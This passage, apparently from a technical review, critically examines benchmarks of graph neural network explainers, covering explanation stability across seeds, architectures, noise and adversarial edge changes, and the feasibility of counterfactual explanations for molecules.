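| NCI1 | 0.38 (−0.06) | 0.39 (−0.20) | 0.51 (−0.27) |

The edges GNNExplainer selects differ between architectures about as much as they differ between two runs on the same GCN. The largest drop in agreement is 0.06, on NCI1. Nearly all of GNNExplainer's apparent sensitivity to the architecture could therefore come from the random seed.

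GNNExplainer and CF² also score almost the same here, both averaging 0.28 on Proteins and 0.80 on AIDS, whichever network replaces the GCN. Two different methods are unlikely to match this closely unless some property of the graphs largely determines the scores, such as a large number of small graphs. This is another sign that the chance estimates based on average sizes are too low. Scores can still fall below this level. TAGExplainer scores 0.18 on Proteins with GraphSAGE, and two rankings that systematically disagree can overlap less than random ones.

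RCExplainer's explanations agree less across architectures than across seeds on every dataset. On Mutagenicity, explanations from different seeds agree at 0.71 to 0.75, but explanations of the other networks agree with those of the GCN at only 0.46 to 0.56, so seed noise cannot account for the whole drop. RCExplainer's agreement across architectures is still higher than GNNExplainer's on all six datasets. An explainer that varies little between seeds can also reveal differences between networks that seed noise would otherwise hide.

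PGExplainer falls between the two. On Mutag, its explanations agree more between architectures than between seeds, probably because the seed average includes so few training runs.

In the published table of GNNX-Bench, PGExplainer is the most stable explainer for all three networks on Mutagenicity and IMDB-B. On the other four datasets, the most stable explainer depends on which network replaces the GCN. The paper's text, however, states that a single explainer was the most stable across all architectures on five of the six datasets.

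The drops for RCExplainer cannot be attributed to architecture alone either. Kosan and colleagues trained each type of network ten times to measure its accuracy, but the stability tables do not compare explanations of one GCN with those of another. Retraining could account for much of the difference, given how much it alone changed Sahoo and Mishra's feature rankings.

The networks also sometimes predict different classes for the same graph, and there is little reason to expect explanations of opposite predictions to match. On Mutag, the average test accuracy is 0.93 for the GCN, 0.95 for the GIN, 0.84 for the GAT and 0.83 for GraphSAGE. A GCN and a GAT with these accuracies must disagree on at least 9% of the test molecules. Such disagreements may explain why RCExplainer's explanations for the GCN agree less with those for the GAT (0.47) and GraphSAGE (0.54) than with those for the GIN (0.76).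 Comparing explanations only on graphs where both networks predict the same class would remove this problem.

### Counterfactual explainers

GNNX-Bench calculates overlap differently for counterfactual explainers, by comparing the graphs that remain after the explainer's changes. These graphs are similar by construction, so the scores look much better.

RCExplainer usually deletes one edge. If two runs delete different edges from a Mutagenicity molecule with 31 edges, the remaining graphs share 29 of the 31 edges and score 0.94, although the two explanations have nothing in common. The reported scores between seeds are 0.96 to 0.98. If all the molecules were of average size, two runs would have chosen the same bond in roughly 40% to 70% of them. Kosan and colleagues note that small changes make the resulting graphs alike, but they still describe the high scores as favourable stability. Comparing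 the deleted edges would be more informative.

The scores also leave out every graph for which either run failed to change the prediction. On AIDS, RCExplainer fails for about 91% of the graphs, so its overlap score there is based on only a small minority of them.

Success rates, which are calculated over all the graphs, hardly depend on the explainer's seed. Across three seeds, sufficiency (lower is better here) varies by at most 0.03 on every dataset except Mutag, which has only about 19 test molecules. Sufficiency does, however, depend heavily on the architecture. The table gives the results for IMDB-B.

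| Explainer | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCExplainer | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| CF² | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CLEAR | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

RCExplainer changes the most predictions with the GCN and CLEAR the fewest, but CLEAR changes the most with each of the other three networks. CLEAR needs 350 to 475 edge changes per graph to do so, several times the number of edges in an average IMDB-B graph, so RCExplainer's single deletion is still far more useful as an explanation. But a benchmark that used only a GCN would misrank these methods' success rates on the other networks.

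The same explainer can also fail with one architecture and succeed with another on the same dataset. On AIDS, RCExplainer changes the prediction for 9% of the graphs with the GCN and 90% with the GAT. The GAT's predictions may be much easier to overturn by deleting an edge, in which case the success rate would depend on the network as much as on the explainer.

### Should different networks have the same explanation?

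Kosan and colleagues treat agreement between architectures as something an explainer should achieve, and call it the hardest kind of stability. This expectation is doubtful, because a post-hoc explainer is meant to describe a particular network, and two accurate networks can rely on different evidence. It is reasonable to expect agreement between seeds, since the network and the reason for its prediction stay the same.

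In the ten-edge graph, suppose again that edge 3 is present in the training data whenever edges 1 and 2 are. A GCN might learn to rely on edges 1 and 2, and a GIN on edge 3. Both would classify every training graph correctly, but their correct explanations would share no edges and so have a Jaccard similarity of 0. An explainer that returned the whole triangle for both networks would appear perfectly stable but be wrong about both.

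Agreement across networks can be desirable when the aim is to learn about the data. A chemist who asks which atoms make a molecule mutagenic has more reason to trust a group of atoms that matters to four architectures than one that matters only to a GAT. But agreement is weak evidence if all four networks have learned the same shortcut.

In a study first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024, Longa and colleagues score each explainer separately on each network, so the networks do not have to agree. They measure how well the explanation matches a planted answer, which they call plausibility, and how the network's output changes when the explanation is removed or when only the explanation is kept. If an explainer does well on the second measure but misses the planted answer for only one architecture, that network may have learned a different rule. If it does badly on both measures, the explainer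 itself is the more likely cause.

The eight architectures cover a wider range than the four in GNNX-Bench. Besides GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE, they include:

- a Chebyshev network, whose layers can each reach several edges away;
- GraphConv, which weights each neighbour's vector by the edge that connects it;
- MinCutPool, which merges groups of nodes between layers;
- Set2Set, which learns how to combine the node vectors into one vector for the graph.

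The twelve explainers include GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. An earlier benchmark by Rathee and colleagues, BAGEL, combined nine explainers with four architectures, but Longa and colleagues wanted to find out why some architectures are easier to explain than others.

Their six datasets test different abilities. In Grid, half of 1,000 random graphs contain a three-by-three grid, and graphs in both classes have 15 to 30 nodes, so a network can't tell the classes apart by size. In Grid-House, a graph is positive only if it contains both a grid and a house. Stars requires the network to count star-shaped patterns, and House-Color depends on node features. The two node-classification datasets are BA-Shapes and Infection, which labels each node by its distance from the nearest infected node.

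Some of the processing steps make comparisons between architectures less direct. The study explains only graphs or nodes that the network classifies correctly, so a weaker network is scored on a different and perhaps easier set. It also discards any mask whose largest and smallest weights differ by less than 0.001, which is sensible because such a mask ranks nothing. But if an explainer often returns flat masks for one architecture, its average omits those cases. Before scoring, the study converts edge masks to node masks by giving each node the average weight of its edges, which can hide differences in how the explainers rank individual edges.

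When a dataset has no planted answer, a benchmarker can test each network on the other network's explanation. Suppose the explainer marks edges 1 and 2 for a GCN and edges 1, 2 and 3 for a GAT. If keeping only edges 1 and 2 preserves the GCN's prediction but changes the GAT's, the explanations differ because edge 3 matters to the GAT. If both explanations preserve each network's prediction equally well, the difference may come only from the random seed, or several sets of edges may be enough to preserve each prediction. Repeating the swap with several explainer seeds and several trained copies of each network would show how often the difference persists.

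## Repeating the test on noisy graphs

Real graphs contain errors. A social network includes accidental links, a measurement can misstate an atom's charge, and someone with something to hide can add misleading links. Researchers have tested explainers on four kinds of noise, each of which calls for a different response.

| Noise | What changes | What a good explainer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random edge changes | The input graph | Mark the same edges while the network still relies on them, and mark an added edge if it affects the prediction |
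| Changed node features | The input graph | Ignore slight errors, but respond if the change turns a carbon atom into nitrogen |
| Deliberately chosen edge flips | The input graph, in a way that preserves the prediction | Keep marking the edges that the network uses |
| Wrong training labels | The network, which learns different weights | Describe what the new network learned, including its mistakes |

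A network may rely on different edges even when its prediction doesn't change. Suppose the explainer marks the first ring in the molecule with two benzene rings, and then a random deletion breaks that ring. The prediction stays positive because of the second ring, which is now the correct explanation and shares no edges with the old one. An explainer that still marked the first ring would look stable even though its explanation was wrong.

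### Early tests

Yuan and colleagues included a noise test in their survey, first posted in 2020 and later revised. For each node in BA-Shapes and BA-Community, they attached two extra nodes to the neighbourhood and left the planted motif intact. They did this ten times per node. Their stability score is the size of the average change in the explainer's accuracy (AUROC against the motif), so a lower score means more stable explanations.

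| Explainer | Accuracy, BA-Shapes | Change, BA-Shapes | Accuracy, BA-Community | Change, BA-Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| PGExplainer | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| GNN-GI | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| DeepLift | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

DeepLift, a decomposition method from image classification, was the most stable and the least accurate. Its accuracy was already close to guessing, so noise could not lower it much. Yuan and colleagues advise reading stability and accuracy together. They left out SubgraphX because it does not give the edge scores that AUROC requires.

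This score can also miss large changes. If an explainer marks one set of wrong edges before noise is added and a different set afterwards, its accuracy is the same both times. Gains on some noisy copies can cancel out losses on others.

Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) introduced RCExplainer in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* and tested it against GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and others. They added noise to node features, randomly added or deleted edges, and kept only the noisy graphs whose prediction did not change. They then compared the explanations directly, treating the top edges of the original explanation as the right answer and computing the AUROC of the noisy graph's explanation against them. RCExplainer did best on every dataset. GNNExplainer scored well below 1 even without noise, because different runs on the same graph gave different explanations.

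### GraphXAI's stability score

GraphXAI has a stricter condition. Agarwal and colleagues slightly change a node's features and edges, and accept the result only if the network predicts the same class and its outputs or node vectors move by no more than a small constant δ. Their score, graph explanation stability (GES), is the largest cosine distance between the original mask M and the mask M′ for any accepted change:

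GES = max [1 − cos(M, M′)].

The distance is 0 for two masks with the same proportions and 1 for two masks with no element in common. If the explainer marks edges 1, 2 and 3 of the ten-edge graph before the change and edges 1, 2 and 7 after it, the cosine is 2/3 and the distance is 0.33. GES measures instability despite its name, so lower values are better. The table gives the SG-BASE values, which are the same in the version Agarwal and colleagues published in March 2023.

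| Explainer | Node masks, GIN | Node masks, GCN | Edge masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.995 |
| PGExplainer | 0.217 | 0.224 | 1.000 |
| SubgraphX | 0.745 | 0.585 | 0.815 |
| Random | 0.920 | 1.55 | 1.167 |

PGExplainer has the most stable node masks of the eight explainers. Agarwal and colleagues report that its instability is 35% below the average of the others. The node results alone imply a larger gap, of 65% with the GIN and 62% with the GCN, so the 35% probably also covers other datasets or kinds of mask.

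The results for edges are hard to believe. PGExplainer scores 1.000 with a reported spread of 0.000, which would mean that a tiny change in the input replaced the entire mask every time. But a trained PGExplainer makes no random draws, and a tiny change in the node vectors should barely change its edge scores. Empty masks or an error in the calculation seem more likely. The random baselines of 1.167 and 1.55 are also odd, because the cosine distance between masks without negative weights cannot exceed 1.

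Part of the instability of GNNExplainer and SubgraphX may come from their own randomness, since GES does not correct for it. Taking the maximum makes this worse. If an explainer's mask moves by 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and by 0.6 in the tenth, whatever the input, the average distance is 0.15, but the expected maximum over ten noisy copies is 0.43.

For node features, GNNExplainer scored 0.999 and random masks 0.997. Even the best method, Guided Backpropagation, scored 0.899, so no explainer gave stable feature masks. Agarwal and colleagues did not compute GES for molecules because it is difficult to change a molecule slightly and keep it plausible.

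### Random extra edges in GNNX-Bench

Kosan and colleagues added edges to molecules by connecting randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes. They then ran the explainer again and computed the Jaccard similarity between its top edges before and after the change. Their test does not require the network's prediction to stay the same, so some explanations may rightly change because the prediction did.

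The paper plots the similarity against the number of added edges and discusses GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, TAGExplainer, CF² and RCExplainer, but not SubgraphX. The inductive methods were consistently more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², which fit each graph separately. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were the most stable, followed by TAGExplainer. Noise affected all the methods, and similarity was lower on IMDB-B, the densest dataset.

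Kosan and colleagues attribute the lead of the inductive methods to their ability to generalise to unseen data, but the test procedure may also favour these methods. In the corresponding test of counterfactual explainers, they trained the inductive methods once on clean graphs and refitted CF² to the noisy ones. If they treated the factual explainers the same way, PGExplainer used the same trained weights for the clean and noisy graphs, while GNNExplainer started again from a new random mask. Only GNNExplainer's curve would then include variation between seeds.

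On IMDB-B, that variation alone lowers GNNExplainer's similarity to 0.18, so its low scores there could arise without noise. Kosan and colleagues suggest that dense graphs are harder because the explainer has more edges to choose from. But the overlap expected by chance is also much lower on IMDB-B than on AIDS. The amount of noise differs too, since five extra edges enlarge the average AIDS molecule by 31% and the average IMDB-B graph by 5%.

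Kosan and colleagues also measured sufficiency under the same noise, using ten-edge explanations. Sufficiency mostly fell as they added edges to Mutagenicity and AIDS graphs. On Proteins and IMDB-B, it fell for some methods and stayed level for others, even though the explanations changed. A benchmark that reports only sufficiency would therefore not show this instability.

### Changed features and flipped edges

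To add feature noise, Kosan and colleagues changed the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes in each graph. In Proteins, which has continuous features, they moved each value by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. In datasets with discrete features, they replaced a node's feature with a randomly chosen one, which in a molecule can turn one element into another. Noise at the same percentage is therefore very mild in Proteins but severe in a molecule.

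In the two datasets plotted, one of each type, similarity dropped as the share of changed nodes rose. PGExplainer did better than most methods, and GNNExplainer did worst on both. Such small changes in Proteins should hardly affect the network, so much of GNNExplainer's poor result there is probably due to its random start. Its explanations from different seeds have a similarity of only 0.28 on Proteins.

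A further test of four factual explainers used edge flips, which delete existing edges as well as adding new ones. Stability fell more than when edges were only added, and GNNExplainer was again the least stable. It is unclear how the flips were chosen, because the text describes an adversarial attack on four datasets while the figure's caption describes random flips on two. Some of the extra loss is unavoidable, since no explainer can mark an edge that has been deleted. If a flip deletes one edge of a ten-edge explanation, the similarity between that explanation and a new ten-edge one can be at most 9/11, or 0.82.

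The results for counterfactual explainers show that their failure rates can depend heavily on the network being explained. With no noise, RCExplainer failed to change the prediction for 40% of Mutag's test molecules. With feature noise on 10% of the nodes it failed for all of them, and at 20% it failed for 75%. CF² improved, from 90% failures with no noise to 25% at 20% noise. Mutag's test set is tiny, but worse data is unlikely to make a method better at its task, so the noise probably made some of the network's predictions easier to change.

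### Edge changes chosen to mislead

Testing with random noise does not measure the worst case. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes to a graph that preserve a correct prediction but alter its explanation as much as possible. They give the example of a network that flags a social media user as malicious. The user has added links to ordinary users, and if an explainer attributes the prediction to those links, suspicion would fall on innocent people.

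To rule out easy attacks, Li, Pang and colleagues forbid the attacker from deleting any edge of the original explanation, allow only a few edges to be changed, and require the distribution of node degrees to stay nearly the same. In some cases, changing two edges in the graph changed 70% of the edges in the explanation. The same kind of attack also changed half the edges marked by a surrogate-based explainer, although it was designed for perturbation-based ones.

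If 70% of the edges in a ten-edge explanation differ, the Jaccard similarity is 3/17, or 0.18. GNNExplainer gets the same score on IMDB-B when only the random seed changes. For an explainer that varies this much, the effect of an attack has to be compared with the effect of a simple rerun. The 70% result is more worrying for explainers whose output barely changes between runs.

In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) chose to attack PGExplainer partly because it had been the most stable explainer in GraphXAI's tests. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the explainer. Small changes to the graph that preserved the predictions led to very different explanations. Changes designed for PGExplainer also disrupted GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and GradCAM. An explainer that scores well under random noise can therefore still be vulnerable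 to deliberate changes.

The effect may have spread to other explainers because the four methods share a weakness, or because the changes led the network to use different evidence, in which case the new explanations are correct. Li, Geisler and colleagues consider it very likely that small changes that preserve the prediction also preserve the essence of what the model does, but they call this a hypothesis. The example with two benzene rings shows how this hypothesis can fail. One check is to take the edges of the old explanation from the altered graph and give only those to the network. If they still yield the prediction, and deleting them from the altered graph still changes it, the explainer was wrong to drop them.

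Li, Geisler and colleagues also describe an earlier study, V-InFoR, which tested six explainers in two ways. The first test randomly flipped 20% of the edges and kept only the graphs whose predictions stayed the same. The second changed up to 10% of the edges to alter the prediction. The explainers were fragile in both tests, but only the first measures stability, because an explanation should change when the prediction does.

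### Wrong training labels

Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023), in *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, trained GCNs and GINs on data in which 5% to 100% of the labels were wrong, and kept the test labels correct. They applied GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to two synthetic datasets, a set of molecules and a set of tweets, and averaged the results over three runs. They scored the explanations with the probability version of fidelity.

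Fidelity+ fell sharply even when the network's accuracy did not. On the tweets, with 20% of the labels wrong, the GCN's accuracy stayed at 0.635, but GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ fell from 0.605 to 0.186. Zhong and colleagues conclude that slight label noise seriously harms explanations. They suspect the main reason is a change in the network's probabilities that accuracy does not capture.

That change alone can produce most of the drop on the synthetic datasets, without any harm to the explanations. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and 20% of its training labels are wrong. At best, a network will give each graph's true class a probability of about 0.8 instead of 1, which still classifies every graph correctly. If deleting the explanation brings the average probability down to 0.5, Fidelity+ is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for clean labels, even if the explainer marks exactly the same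 edges. In general, the expected Fidelity+ is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wrong labels. The table compares these expected values with the measured ones for GNNExplainer and the GCN.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy, BA-2Motifs | Fidelity+, BA-2Motifs | Fidelity+, BA-Multi-Shapes | Expected from confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
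| 20% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The expected and measured values differ by at most 0.07, except on BA-2Motifs with 50% wrong labels. The calculation also accounts for the recovery that Zhong and colleagues noticed when more than 50% of the labels are wrong. A network trained entirely on reversed labels can learn the same patterns as one trained on correct labels and attach the opposite class to them. In one molecule, PGExplainer missed the NO₂ group with 50% wrong labels and found it again with 100%.

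A further reason for doubt is that GNNExplainer's score of 0.496 on clean labels in the label-noise study may be no better than chance. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, random edges had a Fidelity+ of 0.490 on BA-2Motifs, and GNNExplainer had 0.497. If so, the explanations had little quality to lose when noise was added.

Zhong and colleagues reject Fidelity− as a measure of robustness because it falls towards its ideal value of 0 as the labels become more ambiguous. The same objection applies to Fidelity+, since the predicted probability has less room to fall when the network is less confident.

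Some of their results do suggest real damage to the explanations. With the GIN on BA-2Motifs, 15% wrong labels cut PGExplainer's Fidelity+ by 99%, while the network's accuracy was still 0.985. Lower confidence alone should have cut Fidelity+ by only about 30%. PGExplainer trains on the network's own node vectors and predictions, so label noise may disrupt its training as well as the network's. Comparing the marked edges with the planted motifs at each noise level would show damage to the explanations more directly than fidelity does.

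### Separating noise from random variation

To attribute a change to noise, a benchmarker first has to know how much the explanation changes without it. The following procedure works for edge and feature noise:

1. Run the explainer on the clean graph with at least five seeds, and average the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs. Call this J_clean.
2. Create several noisy copies of the graph. Keep those for which the network predicts the same class with nearly the same probabilities, and report how many fail this condition.
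3. Run the explainer on each noisy copy with at least five new seeds, and average the similarity between runs on the same copy. Call this J_noisy.
4. Compare every clean run with every noisy run, and call the average J_between.
5. Compute the effect of the noise as (J_clean + J_noisy)/2 − J_between.
6. Put random edge rankings through the same program to find the chance level.

If noise makes no difference, a clean run differs from a noisy one about as much as from another clean run, so the effect is about 0. Using the same seed for both graphs does not replace the comparison between two clean runs, because an added edge can change which random number each of the other edges receives.

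On Mutagenicity, the similarity between seeds is 0.47 for GNNExplainer and 0.72 for RCExplainer. Suppose that J_noisy equals J_clean for both, and that J_between is 0.40 for GNNExplainer and 0.55 for RCExplainer. RCExplainer's explanations would still be more consistent, but noise would lower its similarity by 0.17 and GNNExplainer's by only 0.07. GNNExplainer's similarity is also closer to the chance level of 0.19 to begin with. Noise would remove 25% of GNNExplainer's margin over chance and 32% of RCExplainer's.

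An inductive explainer should be retrained for each seed in steps 1 and 3. Using one trained explainer on both graphs shows instead what a user who has already trained it would see, and a benchmark can report both results. When the noise deletes edges, the benchmark should compute similarity only over edges present in both graphs and separately count the marked edges that the noise deleted or added.

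Testing label noise requires making the same comparison across networks, because training on each noisy dataset produces a new network. The baseline is the similarity between explanations of several networks trained on clean labels. The test compares these explanations with those of several networks trained on noisy labels, using only graphs that all the networks assign to the same class.

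## Which explainers and questions the benchmarks have left untested

GNNX-Bench (Kosan et al.) reviewed earlier benchmarks and counted seven perturbation-based factual explainers in the literature. GraphXAI and GraphFramEx had together tested three of them: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Neither had tested the other four, GEM, TAGExplainer, CF² and RCExplainer.

The count is correct for these seven methods, but others exist. *GraphFramEx* also tested Occlusion, which removes edges one at a time. Its list of methods classes five as perturbation-based, including Occlusion and PGM-Explainer, although a diagram in the same paper labels PGM-Explainer a surrogate method. The diagram also includes GraphMask, ReFine, Causal Screening and Zorro as perturbation methods. The overview by Kosan and colleagues lists RG-Explainer, which uses reinforcement learning, but GNNX-Bench does not test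 it.

Occlusion matters most of these because it was the strongest perturbation method on GraphFramEx's real datasets. It ranked second to Saliency overall, and first when the target was the network's output and the masks were hard, but it took about 10,000 times as long as Saliency. GNNX-Bench leaves it out, so the two suites do not show whether RCExplainer or TAGExplainer does any better than Occlusion, which simply deletes edges one at a time.

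### Coverage by explainer

The table shows which explainers four of the suites tested.

| Explainer | Family | GraphXAI | GraphFramEx | GNNX-Bench | July 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PGExplainer | Perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SubgraphX | Perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GEM, TAGExplainer | Perturbation | No | No | Yes | No |
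| RCExplainer, CF² | Perturbation, factual or counterfactual | No | No | Yes | No |
| CF-GNNExplainer, CLEAR | Perturbation, counterfactual | No | No | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | No | Yes | No | No |
| GraphMask | Perturbation | No | No | No | Yes |
| PGM-Explainer | Surrogate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GraphLIME | Surrogate | No | No | No | No |
| LRP | Decomposition | No | No | No | Yes |
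| GNN-LRP | Decomposition | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient methods | Gradient | Four | Three | None | Five |
| XGNN, GCFExplainer | Model-level | No | No | No | No |

GNNExplainer is the only explainer that appears in all four benchmarks. GNNX-Bench tests the most perturbation methods but no gradient methods, although gradient methods came first in both GraphFramEx and the July 2026 benchmark. Only one of the four benchmarks tests GEM, TAGExplainer, RCExplainer or CF².

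The B-XAIC suite tests GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on molecules, but not SubgraphX. The BAGEL suite covers nine explainers, but Nerini and colleagues say its plausibility and correctness metrics can't be used on most real graphs because they need reference rationales, which are known explanations to compare against.

An explainer missing from every column may still have been tested elsewhere. *Probing GNN Explainers* tested GraphLIME and GraphMask in 2021, and the survey by Yuan and colleagues tested GNN-LRP.

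The computation GNN-LRP requires may have kept it out of the suites. It scores walks, and to score a subgraph it adds up the scores of all the walks that stay inside. If the subgraph is a triangle whose nodes also pass messages to themselves, a walk in a three-layer network visits four nodes in turn with three choices each time, which gives 3⁴ = 81 walks. With ten layers there are 177,147. In 2022, Xiong and colleagues showed how to get the same total in a single backward pass by adding up the scores at each layer before passing them back, just as a(b + c) takes one multiplication and ab + ac takes two. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of layers, so it is a weak reason for leaving GNN-LRP out of later suites. A benchmark would still need a rule for choosing which subgraphs to score.

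Model-level explainers such as XGNN need different tests. Fidelity and sufficiency compare an explanation with the prediction for one graph, but XGNN's output describes a whole class. *GraphFramEx* leaves out model-level explainers on the grounds that few existed.

### Why the July 2026 benchmark has no PGExplainer or SubgraphX

Nerini and colleagues required every explainer to work on nodes and edges, handle classification and regression, and return scores for features and edges. Because their framework is for industrial use, they also required an explicit open-source licence. They name PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, GraphLIME, DEGREE and CLEAR among the methods that failed, but do not say which criteria each one failed.

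The rule about outputs is enough to exclude PGExplainer and SubgraphX, since neither explains node features. But the rule is stricter than the metrics require. Edge Pertinence and edge Effective Compactness use only edge scores, so PGExplainer could have been tested on edges and its feature results left blank.

The criteria also affect the main conclusion, that Input×Gradient matches or beats more complex and graph-specific explainers. Six of the eight methods that met them are general techniques for neural networks that work backwards from the output. Only GNNExplainer and GraphMask were designed for graphs, so the conclusion about graph-specific explainers is based on two methods.

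### Counterfactual explainers on graph classification

GNNX-Bench, which Kosan and colleagues describe as the first benchmark of counterfactual explainers, tests four of them. Three work on whole graphs. RCExplainer trains a neural network to choose edges to delete, CF² fits a mask to each graph, and CLEAR uses a variational autoencoder to generate a variation of the input graph.

The table gives the share of test graphs for which each method changed the GCN's prediction, with the average number of edges changed in brackets.

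| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 60% (1.1) | 10% (1.0) | 45% (17.2) |
| Mutagenicity | 60% (1.0) | 50% (2.8) | Out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 28% (1.0) | 19% (8.6) | 4% (218.6) |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10% (1.0) | 4% (10.5) | Out of memory |
| AIDS | 9% (1.0) | 2% (5.3) | 16% (164.9) |
| Proteins | 4% (1.0) | 0% | Out of memory |

RCExplainer has the best results on most datasets, but it fails on about 90% of the graphs in AIDS and ogbg-molhiv and on 96% of those in Proteins. Kosan and colleagues conclude that there is much room for improvement.

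It is unclear how many more predictions deletions could change, because no deletion can change a prediction that depends on a pattern being absent. RCExplainer's successes also took almost exactly one deletion each, so perhaps two or three deletions would have changed many of the other predictions.

An exhaustive search would show how close RCExplainer's 9% is to the best possible result on small molecules. The average AIDS graph has 16 edges, which gives 16 single deletions and 120 pairs. Trying all of them on 200 test graphs takes about 27,000 runs of the network, which is little compute for a three-layer GCN. If the search found deletions that changed 10% of the predictions, RCExplainer would be near the limit. If it found them for 60%, the low figure would be due to the explainer. GNNX-Bench does not include such a baseline.

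Results also depend on the network being explained. On ogbg-molhiv, RCExplainer's success rate rises from 10% with the GCN to 80% with GraphSAGE, and on Proteins it rises from 4% with the GCN to 70% with the GIN. Its explanations stay between one and two edges throughout. The size of CF²'s explanations varies more. On Mutag, it changes one edge on average with the GAT and 20 with the GIN, about as many as the average molecule has. CLEAR's averages on AIDS range from 201 to 667 edges.

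Kosan and colleagues also added random edges to the graphs before running the counterfactual explainers. RCExplainer still performed best on both success rate and explanation size. Explanations of the clean and noisy graphs overlapped by nearly the same amount for RCExplainer and CF².

The 2026 comparison by Villia and colleagues extends this work to explainers that also add edges.

### Counterfactual explainers on node classification

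For node classification, Kosan and colleagues compared CF-GNNExplainer with CF² on three synthetic datasets. They measured correctness as the share of changed edges that belong to the planted motif.

| Dataset | Method | Predictions changed | Edges changed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 24% | 4.6 | 75% |
| Tree-Grid | CF-GNNExplainer | 91% | 1.4 | 93% |
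| Tree-Grid | CF² | 1% | 7.0 | 14% |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 63% | 1.4 | 92% |
| BA-Shapes | CF² | 75% | 4.2 | 69% |

The paper describes CF-GNNExplainer as consistently better. CF-GNNExplainer's changes were always smaller and more often correct, but CF² changed more predictions on BA-Shapes. The spread reported for that CF² result is 0.88, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1 and is probably a misprint.

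The accuracy figures need to be compared with a chance level. In Tree-Cycles, all six edges of a ring lie within three hops of every node on the ring, so they make up much of the neighborhood that a three-layer network uses to classify each of those nodes. A random deletion from that neighborhood would therefore often remove a ring edge too.

GNNX-Bench's node classification table has no results for RCExplainer or CLEAR. According to the caption, only CF-GNNExplainer and CF² can explain node classification, but the paper's overview lists RCExplainer and CLEAR for both node and graph classification. The recommendation to use CF-GNNExplainer for nodes is therefore based only on a comparison with CF² on synthetic graphs.

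### Counterfactuals that are not molecules

If someone wants to act on a counterfactual, for example by making a similar molecule that isn't toxic, the altered graph has to be a possible molecule. Kosan and colleagues tested one requirement for this, that the graph stay connected, as it is for most molecules. They used the share of connected graphs in the original test set to calculate how many to expect.

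| Dataset | Method | Expected connected | Found connected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | RCExplainer | 233 | 70 | below 0.00001 |
| Mutagenicity | CF² | 207 | 0 | below 0.00001 |
| AIDS | RCExplainer | 17.6 | 8 | below 0.00001 |
| AIDS | CF² | 1.76 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Mutag | RCExplainer | 11 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Mutag | CF² | 4 | 1 | 0.13 |

The result for Mutagenicity is clear, but the results from smaller samples are less certain. The expected counts for AIDS are consistent with a test set in which 88% of molecules are connected and CF² produced only two counterfactuals. If so, the probability that both would be disconnected by chance is 0.12², or 0.014, which is low but well above the published 0.0001. The published value matches a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small counts.

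The expected counts for Mutag are whole numbers, which suggests that every original molecule was connected. If so, CF² broke up three of four molecules and RCExplainer broke up two of eleven. The p-values for Mutag are therefore not very reassuring.

RCExplainer's failures follow largely from its design. It usually deletes a single bond, which splits the molecule unless the bond is part of a ring. Deleting a different bond would often split the molecule too.

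Connectedness is also a poor measure of what chemists want. In one Mutag molecule, RCExplainer changed the prediction by deleting one bond, while CF² deleted three, removing the whole NO₂ group. The chemists Kosan and colleagues consulted clearly preferred the answer from CF². But an NO₂ group has two internal bonds and one to the rest of the molecule, so deleting all three leaves three isolated atoms. Unless the program discards isolated atoms, the chemists' preferred answer counts as infeasible.

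A connected graph can still represent a chemically impossible molecule. For two example molecules, CLEAR's counterfactuals broke valence rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form, and so did CF²'s counterfactual for the second. Kosan and colleagues propose adding a generative model to the explainer's loss so that the explainer favours graphs that resemble real ones. A benchmark could also check valence directly with chemistry software.

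### The three main explainers by question

The next table shows which studies have run each kind of test on GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. A dash means that none of the named studies covers that combination of explainer and test.

| Test | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges between seeds | GNNX-Bench | GNNX-Bench | – |
| Variation of scores between seeds | GraphFramEx | GraphFramEx | GraphFramEx |
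| Small random changes to the graph | GraphXAI, GNNX-Bench | GraphXAI, GNNX-Bench | GraphXAI |
| Wrong training labels | Zhong and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | – |
| Overlap of edges between architectures | GNNX-Bench | GNNX-Bench | – |
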